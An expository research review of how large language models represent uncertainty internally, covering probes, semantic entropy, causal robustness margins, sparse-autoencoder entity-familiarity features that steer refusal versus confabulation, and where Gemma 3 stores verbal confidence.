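Agreement among sampled answers can be a poor guide to correctness on questions that involve common misconceptions. In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) measured how often ten sampled answers agreed in three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Agreement distinguished correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.83 on TriviaQA, but 0.44 to 0.54, or about chance, on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

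A model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answer with a retrieved document in the prompt may have learned something false, or the document may be distracting it. Semantic entropy is low in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) distinguishes them by asking the same question six times without the document. If the model then reliably answers correctly, the document caused the error.

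Accuracy probes can in principle detect consistent errors, because their labels mark such answers as wrong. Even perfectly trained semantic entropy probes lack this advantage. The advantage only helps if the hidden states contain some sign of the error and the accuracy probe's direction transfers to new questions.

### Question difficulty or the model's own state?

A probe can predict a model's errors without detecting anything about what the model knows. If a model is good at geography and bad at sport, a probe that recognises only the topic can do better than chance. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well such cues predict errors. They gave the questions to a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on its output to predict which questions Llama 3 8B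 would answer correctly. The encoder had no access to Llama's hidden states and was too small to hold much factual knowledge.

This classifier reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets. Seo and colleagues then made the shortcuts harder to use by using different topics in the training and test sets. On the Mintaka trivia dataset, they also removed questions with only two possible answers. The table compares a probe on Llama's hidden states with the question-only classifier.

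| Dataset | Hidden-state probe | Question only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, separate topics | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.771 | 0.667 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, separate topics, no two-option questions | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 |
| Explain, original | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, separate topics | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

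On ParaRel, the probe's high original score came mostly from information in the question. The hidden states added more when the question was less predictive, and less on Explain, which asks for longer answers. In all six rows the probe scored higher than a baseline using only the question, so the hidden states seem to carry some information specific to the model.

The differences are only a rough measure of this information because AUROC values are not additive, and the small encoder and the probe may pick up partly different features of a question. A question's difficulty can be a good reason for a model to be uncertain. The problem is the stronger claim that a probe shows a model checking whether it knows a specific fact.

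Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, applied a stricter comparison to three small chat models. The 784 questions included obscure facts that the models had probably encountered in training but were expected to get wrong. Without such questions, the test would compare old, easy facts with recent events, and a probe could predict errors from a recent date alone. Kazei compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that used only features of the prompt, one of which was given the expected difficulty of each question.

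For Qwen3 1.7B, a probe on hidden states predicted correct answers only 2.4 percentage points better than the best prompt-only classifier. On the obscure questions alone, it did 2.5 points worse. Both differences were within the variation between test runs.

In Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, hidden states added 21 to 25 points over the prompt on PopQA and TriviaQA. When Kazei moved the probe to another dataset, it kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while transfer collapsed for Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. Size does not seem to explain the difference, because Qwen3 4B was within 2 points of the smaller Qwen model. Kazei notes that Llama 3's post-training included refusals for questions the model had confidently answered wrong, and that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. This training might make information about correctness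 easier to decode, but comparing three model families cannot isolate its effect.

### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

High semantic entropy can also arise when a model knows all the relevant facts. "Who won the Wimbledon final?" has many correct answers because it does not specify a year or an event. Researchers call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty that would remain even with perfect knowledge aleatoric. Semantic entropy combines the two, but a model should look something up when its uncertainty is epistemic, and ask for clarification or accept several answers when it is aleatoric.

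In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to determine whether a model's uncertainty about individual tokens in ordinary text comes from a lack of knowledge or from unpredictability in the text. The true probability of each next token is unknown, so they used a much larger model's predictions instead. If the small model is uncertain and the large one is confident, the small model probably lacks knowledge. If both are uncertain, the text is probably hard to predict, as after "My favourite colour is".

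Linear probes on the small model's hidden states could predict where the larger model would be more confident, and probes trained on one kind of text worked on others. The small model's hidden states therefore contain some information about whether its uncertainty could be reduced. But the larger model's confidence is an imperfect measure of this, because the larger model may lack the same knowledge or be confidently wrong.

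Later studies looked for more specific causes of uncertainty. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) found that while a model is still reading a question, very few neurons, sometimes only one, carry information about whether the question is ambiguous. Probes on these neurons transferred across datasets. Yet models often answer ambiguous questions confidently instead of asking what the user meant, so information that a probe can easily detect may have little effect on the answer, although Zhang and colleagues could also control the signal by intervening on the neurons.

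*U-Space* (2026) distinguishes four forms of uncertainty: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. It builds a direction for each by subtracting the vectors for words that express certainty from those for words that express uncertainty. This makes the directions easier to interpret but limits them to uncertainty the model can put into words. *U-Space* therefore combines them with a separate signal for uncertainty that the model may be unable to report.

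### Shared circuits for answers and uncertainty

Any information about uncertainty in hidden states could come from the computation that produces the answer or from a separate one that assesses that answer. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared these possibilities in eight Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 32 times and trained a probe on the last layer to predict the fraction of correct answers. They then damaged or restored parts of the model and checked whether the probe's estimate changed along with the probability of a correct answer.

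One method was causal tracing. Teplica and colleagues replaced the starting vectors for the subject of a question with zeros, which removes information about, say, Prince Edward Island. They then restored the original hidden state at one location at a time. If answering and uncertainty depend on the same parts of the model, each restoration should bring back the same proportion of both:

$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}} \approx \frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

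Here $m$ is the model's probability for the first token of the correct answer, and $p$ is the probe's estimate. Suppose removing the subject lowers $m$ from 0.8 to 0.1 and $p$ from 0.9 to 0.3. If restoring one hidden state raises $p$ to 0.6, recovering half of its drop, then $m$ should also recover half of its drop and rise to 0.45.

This prediction explained more than 60% of the variance in $m$ for most of the questions tested. The important locations usually fell into two clusters, one in the earlier layers at the subject and one in the later layers at the end of the prompt. Teplica and colleagues also zeroed the output of whole attention blocks and feed-forward layers. When they removed one component at a time, the effects on the probe and on accuracy matched better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. The median variance explained was 33%, lower than in causal tracing.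 Removing random groups of components gave similar support in all but one combination.

The researchers conclude that uncertainty comes largely from the same circuits as the answer, but they found some differences. Answer and uncertainty information often reached the end of the prompt through attention heads in different layers. For the question "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the token "Google" lowered the probability of the correct answer but raised the probe's confidence.

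The experiments do not rule out a separate assessment that depends on the result of the first computation. Without information about Prince Edward Island, the model cannot answer the question, and a later circuit cannot assess the answer either. Whole layers are also large enough to contain more than one circuit. Causal tracing also excluded questions for which the model gave the correct answer a probability of 5% or less. This removed most confident mistakes, which are the best cases for distinguishing confidence from correctness.

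### What an intervention adds

The probe in these experiments is separate from the model, which never receives the probe's estimate. Damage to the model can change that estimate whether or not any later step in the model uses the same information. A probe may also combine features, such as the topic, the question format and the familiarity of a name, that the model uses for unrelated purposes. The weighted sum of these features could predict uncertainty well even if no component of the model computes it.

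The probes that best predicted semantic entropy in Llama 2 7B used the last five of its 32 layers. Little processing remains after that point, so a signal in a middle layer has more opportunity to affect the output. Only an intervention can show whether later layers use such a signal. *Toward Better Generalisation* makes this point about an earlier probe, which transferred across many datasets but whose direction nobody had shown to affect the model's behaviour.

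In *Semantic Entropy Neurons* (2024), Han, Kossen and colleagues trained a probe with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. They found that a very small set of neurons predicted semantic entropy as well as the full set did. Intervening on these neurons changed how much the meaning of the model's answers varied, so they have a causal effect on semantic entropy. But anything that flattens the token probabilities, including a higher temperature, can make sampled answers more varied, so the result does not show that the model uses these neurons to assess an answer or decide what to do with it.

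Kazei's steering experiments show that an apparently strong effect can be misleading. In Qwen3 1.7B, adding a vector to the hidden state before the answer made the model begin most of its previously wrong answers with a typical refusal opening, often the word "As", but only about a third of them continued as actual refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing the hidden state, produced the same proportion of refusals, so the vector seems to have worked mainly by changing the first words. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact, so it did not appear to change the model's knowledge.

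A more informative intervention would change a confidence signal and measure the effect on a decision that should depend on it, such as whether to answer. Komanduri and colleagues cite evidence from Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues that some internal confidence signals affect such decisions.

### How small a push changes an answer

Komanduri and colleagues used interventions to measure uncertainty. If a slight disturbance inside the model changes an answer, the computation behind that answer is fragile. They define an answer's causal robustness margin as the smallest disturbance that changes its meaning.

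They obtained the direction of the push from the Jacobian lens, a method that Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It estimates how a small change at one layer would, on average, affect the final residual stream. This makes it possible to translate a hidden state into the tokens that the model is inclined to produce, and to find a vector $v_\ell$ that promotes a chosen token. Komanduri and colleagues read out the top token at each of the last ten layers, just before the answer, and selected the one that appeared most often. They then pushed all ten layers towards or away from that token:

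$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\frac{\|h_\ell\|}{\|v_\ell\|}\,v_\ell$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, each push is 5% as long as the hidden state it changes. The tests covered both directions and increased $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01, stopping at the first change in meaning. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Agreement is the share of ten sampled answers that match, and the last three columns give AUROCs for detecting incorrect answers.

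| Dataset | Margin, correct answers | Margin, incorrect answers | Margin alone | Agreement alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.047 | 0.743 | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| PopQA | 0.127 | 0.043 | 0.670 | 0.821 | 0.832 |
| SciQ | 0.112 | 0.045 | 0.693 | 0.717 | 0.747 |
| MedQA | 0.058 | 0.032 | 0.706 | 0.665 | 0.721 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.182 | 0.137 | 0.579 | 0.524 | 0.569 |

Correct answers withstood stronger pushes on average in all three models and on all five datasets. The margin alone is a modest error detector, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.75. Adding it to agreement among samples improved detection, most clearly in Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA, where the AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.75. Adding it to token entropy helped less, and on the medical exam questions of MedQA it lowered the AUROC in every model.

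Part of the margin probably reflects ordinary output confidence, since a small push is enough to change the answer when two answers are nearly tied. The margin correlated with token entropy, although the strength of the correlation varied widely. The margin is also not necessarily the smallest push that could change an answer. Komanduri and colleagues tried only two opposite directions for each question, and a shorter push towards a specific competing answer might have worked.

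The margin is also vulnerable to consistent errors. Llama's incorrect answers on TruthfulQA were about three times as robust as its incorrect answers on TriviaQA. The comparison is imperfect because a language model judged whether the meaning had changed on TruthfulQA, while text matching was used for TriviaQA. Still, the computation behind a well-learned misconception may be as stable as the computation behind a fact.

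In a final experiment, Komanduri and colleagues tested whether learning a fact makes the answer more robust. They trained the models on Wikipedia material about some of the people and things in PopQA. Llama's accuracy on questions about these subjects rose from 11% to 55%, and its average margin rose from 0.042 to 0.060. For subjects outside the training material, accuracy barely changed and the margin fell slightly. For answers that went from wrong to right, the margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072.

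The same training had a less specific effect on Qwen2.5 7B. Its margin rose by 0.018 for subjects covered by the training and by 0.016 for other subjects, even though its accuracy on the other subjects rose by only one percentage point. Most of the added robustness in this model seems to come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the facts it learned.

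## Entity-recognition features that change attention

A chat model asked about an obscure athlete may decline to answer or invent something. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in the middle layers of Gemma 2 models that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones and influence which of these the model does. Adding these directions to the residual stream also changes how strongly later attention heads attend to the name, which last-layer entropy neurons cannot do. The directions are therefore a candidate for a reliability signal that changes processing within a single forward pass (one run of the model over the text).

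### Sparse autoencoders

Ferrando and colleagues found the directions with sparse autoencoders, the tool that Sun and colleagues used to find null-space features in Gemma 2 2B. A hidden state $x$ mixes many pieces of information, which the autoencoder tries to separate by writing $x$ as a sum of directions $d_j$ from its dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

The number $a_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$, and $b$ is a constant vector. The autoencoder computes each activation from $x$ with learned weights and sets it to zero if it falls below a learned threshold. Training minimises

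$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\,\|a(x)\|_0$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt state, $\|a(x)\|_0$ counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. This pushes the autoencoder to describe each hidden state with few features, which often makes them easier to interpret. Researchers then name a feature after the texts that activate it, so the name is an interpretation and can be wrong. Steering follows directly from the formula, since adding $\alpha d_j$ to the stream amounts to raising the activation of feature $j$ by $\alpha$.

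### Finding features for known and unknown names

The experiments used public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and later for Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had each model complete statements about them, such as where a player was born. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

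The researchers recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's separation score is the share of known names that activate it minus the share of unknown names that do, or the reverse for unknown-entity features. A known-entity feature active on 80% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.7. To find features that work for all kinds of names, they took each feature's lowest score across the four categories and picked the feature with the highest result. They excluded features active on more than 2% of tokens in random text.

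The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The model's top known-entity feature is active on "LeBron James" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while its top unknown-entity feature is active on "Wilson Brown" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

As a further check, they tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

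| Share of songs | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activated the unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Activated the known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |

The results follow the expected pattern, but the separation between known and unknown entities is far from clean. In both Gemma models, the unknown-entity feature was inactive on nearly half of the songs. Some song titles may also resemble older text that the models had seen.

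Familiar names are easier to predict token by token, so the features might only track how predictable a token is. On general web text, Ferrando and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.07 between the features' activations and the probability of the current token, and concluded that predictability does not explain the features. This test is weaker than it looks because the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a feature that rare can hardly correlate strongly with token probability. If one treats the feature as simply on or off, its correlation of 0.067 corresponds to a gap in token probability of almost 0.9 standard deviations between the tokens that activate it and the rest. Comparing known and unknown names with equally predictable tokens would be a better test.

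### Steering refusal and invention

Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. They added a feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn, and used ten random features as controls. The unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every time. In one example, it made the model refuse even a question about a famous basketball player. The known-entity feature lowered refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, who does not exist.

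They also changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell sharply, which is evidence that the chat model normally uses this direction when it refuses. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions, so fine-tuning probably connected an existing signal to refusal.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals. The added steering vectors were also very large, about twice the length of the residual stream in Gemma 2 2B. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, that model answered "Berlin" without steering, declined to answer at steering strengths of 200 to 400, and described him as a professional soccer player at 500.

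Steering works more smoothly in a newer model, Gemma 4 12B. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) computed a familiarity direction by subtracting the average hidden state for obscure and invented Polish athletes from the average for famous ones. Steering the model towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering it towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model then fluently invented biographies. The steering vectors were about 39% and 13% as long as the hidden state, much smaller than in the earlier experiment.

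However, Brzezinka applied them at every token position, including during the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can control refusal, but not that refusals normally depend on how the model read the name. The steering tests also used the same 42 athletes per group that were used to derive the direction. Random directions of equal length never caused a refusal, but they garbled the output, which makes them a weak control.

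### How the features change attention

When a transformer recalls a fact about a named person, early attention heads combine the tokens of the name at its last token, where the early layers add information about the person. Later heads attend from the end of the prompt to that token and copy over the relevant attributes. If entity-recognition features change how much these later heads attend to the name, they control how much stored information reaches the answer.

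Ferrando and colleagues located the heads with activation patching. They ran a prompt about an unknown entity, replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt about a known entity, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the known entity's answer. Two of the heads that moved it in Gemma 2 2B were head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the layer 18 head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and the layer 20 head promotes "NBA" and "basketball".

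Without intervention, both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. This difference does not show that the features affect attention, because the hidden states of known and unknown names differ in many other ways. The researchers therefore added a feature's direction at the last token of the name and measured the attention from the end of the prompt to that token.

The change works through the name's key vector $k$, which each head compares with the query $q$ from the end of the prompt. Leaving out learned scales and the encoding of position, the attention score after steering is

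$$\frac{q\cdot k'}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{q\cdot W_K\,(x+\alpha d_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;\rho'}$$

where $W_K$ is the matrix that produces keys and $\rho'$ is the normalisation's divisor after steering. If $q\cdot W_K d_j$ is negative, the feature lowers the score. Suppose the name receives half of a head's attention and the feature lowers its score by 1. Its weight falls from 0.50 to $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+1)$, or about 0.27, so the head brings over only about half as much from the name as before.

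This mechanism can weaken the contribution of one name without affecting the other names in the prompt, whereas an entropy neuron rescales all the evidence at once. The mechanism also acts before the model has selected an answer.

In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature reduced attention to the name even when the name was famous, and the known-entity feature increased it. The effect was strongest in the heads that extract attributes. Ferrando and colleagues chart the changes for each head but do not give a single number for their overall size.

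They do report how reliably the effect exceeds that of random features. For each model, they compared the top known- and unknown-entity features with ten random autoencoder features, using 100 prompts and the same layer and strength. This control matters because adding any long vector at the name increases the divisor $\rho'$ and so shrinks everything else in the key. The table shows in how many of the ten comparisons the average change in attention was significantly larger, in the expected direction, for the entity feature than for the random one.

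| Model | Known-entity feature raised attention | Unknown-entity feature lowered attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The result is well supported except for the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 9B. That model's second-ranked unknown-entity feature passed 9 of 10 comparisons, but testing another feature after the first failed increases the chance of a false positive.

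The steering strength in these tests was 100 for the Gemma models, which is between a third and a half of the residual stream's norm in Gemma 2 2B. This is much weaker than the steering that caused refusals, but it still adds the feature artificially. Removing the unknown-entity feature from an unfamiliar name and checking whether attention rises would show more directly what the feature does in normal use.

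It is also unclear how much of the change in the model's answers comes from attention. Steering the name's hidden state changes the keys, but also the value vectors that the heads copy and the input to every later layer at that position. Researchers could test this by steering the feature while holding all attention weights at their original values. If the model still refused, refusal would not depend on the change in attention.

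Attention to the name affects the answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the name in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. This changed the output distribution considerably when the model would otherwise have stated a correct fact. They also found that output entropy was higher when little information arrived from the name. The model then spread its probability over many plausible answers, such as common first names for somebody's father. A feature that reduces attention to a name could therefore raise output entropy by changing what the model retrieves, with no separate adjustment at the end.

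### Default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports related features in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active for any question from a user, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about someone the model knows well, such as Michael Jordan, known-entity features inhibit the "can't answer" features and the model answers. When the question is about the made-up "Michael Batkin", nothing inhibits the "can't answer" features, so the model declines.

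The model declines to answer unless something familiar suppresses the refusal, so it does not have to detect that a particular fact is missing. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, Claude stated that Batkin plays chess.

The default refusal can also fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Some of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Anthropic describes this as a misfire in which recognising the name switches off the refusal, and the model then has to produce a plausible answer without the relevant fact.

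The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The circuit is therefore probably incomplete. The method also does not trace what causes attention patterns, so it cannot show whether the known-entity features change attention in Claude as they do in Gemma. In the part of the circuit the researchers mapped, familiarity acts directly on refusal.

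A small replication posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, had mixed results. It used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. The base model did not refuse by default and guessed that Batkin plays golf, which fits the idea that fine-tuning creates the default refusal. Ablating all 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin lowered the probability of "basketball" from 73% to 42%, but ablating the same number of random features lowered it about as much.

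The post also reports ablating 106 features that three famous names shared. This lowered the probability by 1.8 points, compared with 7.0 for ablating 535 random features. The post concludes that the shared features are not the recognition circuit, but their effect per feature was slightly larger than that of the random ones, so the test does not settle the question.

Refusal also depends on more than familiarity, which seems to be one of several inputs to a more general refusal mechanism. In Brzezinka's tests, Gemma 4 12B declined 52 to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of those about cities. Bielik 11B, PLLuM 12B and Qwen3 14B never declined in 1,600 answers each, although probes could distinguish real names from invented ones in all three. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a direction in Llama,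 Qwen and Gemma models shared by refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals of harmful requests.

### Familiar names and false facts

A model can recognise a name and know very little about the person. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared familiarity with accuracy in four Polish models. Probes of the models' hidden states separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly at every size, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. Yet when asked about 42 famous athletes, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was correct in all five attempts for none of them, while the 11-billion-parameter model was correct in all five for 19. Under more lenient grading, the numbers were 6 and 33. Telling famous names from invented ones is an easy task, so the probes may have missed improvements in the larger models.

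Cheang and colleagues studied cases in which the model does retrieve information about a familiar name, but the information is wrong. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", because Obama and Chicago often appear together in text. They classified a wrong answer as *associated* if blocking attention to the name changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 other errors.

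A probe on the attention from the end of the prompt to the name distinguished correct answers from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.58, but from other errors with 0.92. Part of this gap comes from the method, since the classification relied on blocking that attention. A probe that used the last token's hidden state instead of attention weights showed a similar gap, with AUROCs of 0.69 for associated errors and 0.93 for the others.

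Training had the same limit. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors. On new questions, the model declined 82% of those that led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

Attention to a name therefore seems to depend on how much the model has stored about it, which still gives some indication of accuracy. The share of Llama's answers that were correct rose from 5% for the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia to 52% for the most-viewed, but the share that were associated errors also rose, from 1% to 14%. A mechanism that passes on more information about familiar names would pass on these errors as well as facts.

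Fame does not always make errors more likely. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models on questions that offered a choice of scientists. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. In one Claude setting, the error rate was 17% in those cases and 34% in the others. The models may have enough information about a famous scientist to rule them out. The study measured fame using Wikipedia, not the models' internal features, so it does not test the misfire directly.

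Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that comes closer to tracking whether a specific answer will be right. In the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B, its activation just before the answer distinguished correct from incorrect responses with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature is active on statements that something, such as the cause of a fire, is undisclosed or under investigation. Ferrando and colleagues did not test whether the feature affects attention.

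A reliability signal would be more useful if it came in degrees. To test whether the familiarity signal does, Brzezinka compared the familiarity scores of 1,200 real Polish people and cities with their Wikipedia page views. The rank correlation was 0.57 in Bielik 11B, which was trained mainly on Polish text, but only 0.09 in Gemma 4 12B and 0.11 in Qwen3 14B. Further training on Polish text seems to strengthen the correlation, which was 0.10 in Mistral NeMo 12B and 0.28 in PLLuM 12B, its Polish adaptation. For Polish names, then, Gemma 4's familiarity signal distinguishes real names from invented ones but only weakly tracks how well known the real ones are.

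### Evidence from larger models

Probes can read similar information from much larger models. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes to flag invented names and other invented entities while a model writes. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. They also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, so they probably detect more than whether a name is familiar. Like other probing results, these don't show whether the model uses the information.

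The evidence that familiarity features change attention still comes from three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, all released in 2024. Brzezinka's experiments with Gemma 4 measured refusals but not attention. Repeating the attention test on larger and newer models is now easier because Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools, lists sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B, Olmo 3 32B, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

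## Confidence signals that decide whether a model answers

Entity-recognition features respond to a name before the model has an answer. Once the model has an answer, it could also assess that answer and use the assessment to decide how much confidence to state, whether to withhold the answer, or whether to change it. A team at Google DeepMind studied these three decisions in 2026, mostly in Gemma 3 27B, a chat model the company released in 2025.

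### First-order and second-order confidence

Neuroscientists distinguish two ways a system could estimate its confidence in its own decision. First-order confidence is based on the strength of the evidence behind the decision. For example, someone watching a cloud of moving dots can compare the evidence for "left" and "right", and use the difference both to choose and to judge how sure to be. Second-order confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the decision that uses at least partly different information. Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw developed the second-order account in a 2017 paper on how people assess their own choices.

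In a language model, first-order confidence would be read from the token probabilities that produced the answer. Second-order confidence would require a further computation that assesses how well the finished answer fits the question. The difference resembles that between recall and recognition. A person asked to name the capital of Australia may say "Sydney" and realise on hearing it that the answer is wrong.

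Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, argue that only a second-order system can detect its own errors, because first-order confidence depends on the same signal that produced the error. That is a little too strong, because a first-order system whose most likely answer to an open question has a probability of 0.2 already has evidence that the answer is probably wrong. But if a model answers two questions with a probability of 0.9 each and only one answer is right, a first-order system has to assign both the same confidence, whereas a second-order system could flag the wrong one. The two accounts therefore differ on whether a model can detect wrong answers to which it gave a high probability, and on whether its stated confidence contains information that the token probabilities lack.

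### How Gemma 3 27B stores its confidence

Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer TriviaQA questions. They then showed the model each question with the answer it had given and asked it to pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model answered 77% correctly, and its ratings were fairly informative, with an AUROC of 0.71 and an expected calibration error of 0.12.

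The model might compute its confidence only at the final colon, the last token of the prompt, from which it produces the rating. Or it might have stored its confidence at an earlier token and retrieve it to produce the rating. The newline right after the answer is a good place to look for a stored signal. Attention can't reach later tokens, so nothing at the newline can depend on the request for a rating that follows it.

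The first experiment used steering vectors. For each layer and position, the researchers averaged the hidden states over 25 answers the model had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average over 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vectors should not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding a vector at the newline raised the stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. The effect peaked later at the final colon, in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline or at the last token before the answer. The vectors were 6% or 15% as long as the residual stream, far shorter than those that made Gemma 2 2B refuse questions about familiar people.

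The researchers used activation patching to test whether the hidden state at the newline is enough to restore a confidence rating. They took answers with high ratings and replaced the starting vectors of the answer tokens with averages. This removed the answer's content from the model's input, and its confidence fell to the lowest class. They then put back the newline's original hidden state at a single layer. At layer 25 this recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's state recovered nothing. Restoring the state at the final colon in the late layers recovered almost everything, as expected, because the model computes its rating directly from that state.

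The newline might still hold the content of the answer rather than the model's confidence in it. To check, Kumaran and colleagues moved the newline's hidden state from one question to another of similar length. Moving a state from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one lowered the confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between answers with equal confidence. The newline must therefore contain something that low-confidence answers have in common. This could be a finished judgement of confidence, or it could be a feature such as unfamiliar names or obscure topics, which the model could turn into a rating later.

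To trace the route of the confidence signal, the researchers blocked attention between chosen positions, 12 layers at a time. They used a short prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the newline changed about 21% of ratings, with the peak in layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the newline to the answer changed about 20%, with the peak in layers 22 to 28. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and the answer changed only about 10%, no more than blocking its attention to an uninformative token. The order of the layers suggests that information moves first from the answer tokens to the newline, and later from the newline to the final colon.

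In the original prompt, more than a hundred tokens separate the newline from the final colon, and blocking the direct link between the two had no effect. The information could have travelled through the tokens in between, so the researchers also blocked attention to the newline from all later tokens at once.

| Blocked attention in the original prompt | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| From all later tokens to the answer | 70% |
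| The same, but the newline could still read the answer | 40% |
| From all later tokens to the last answer token | 50% |
| The same, but the newline could still read that token | 20% |
| From all later tokens to the newline | 20% |
| From the final colon to an uninformative token | about 10% |

The newline is an important route for confidence information but not the only one. When no other position could read the answer, 40% of ratings still changed.

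The newline played the same role in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping also worked at the newline, but replacing its state with an average had no effect, whereas in Gemma it had partly disrupted the ratings. Probes found information about confidence throughout Magistral's written reasoning, most of it near the end, so the model could probably retrieve it from there instead.

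### More than token probabilities

To test the first-order account, Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict the stated confidence from six summaries of the answer tokens' log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum, variance, first token's value and last token's value. Together these explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. Adding the newline's hidden state at layer 40 explained a further 38%.

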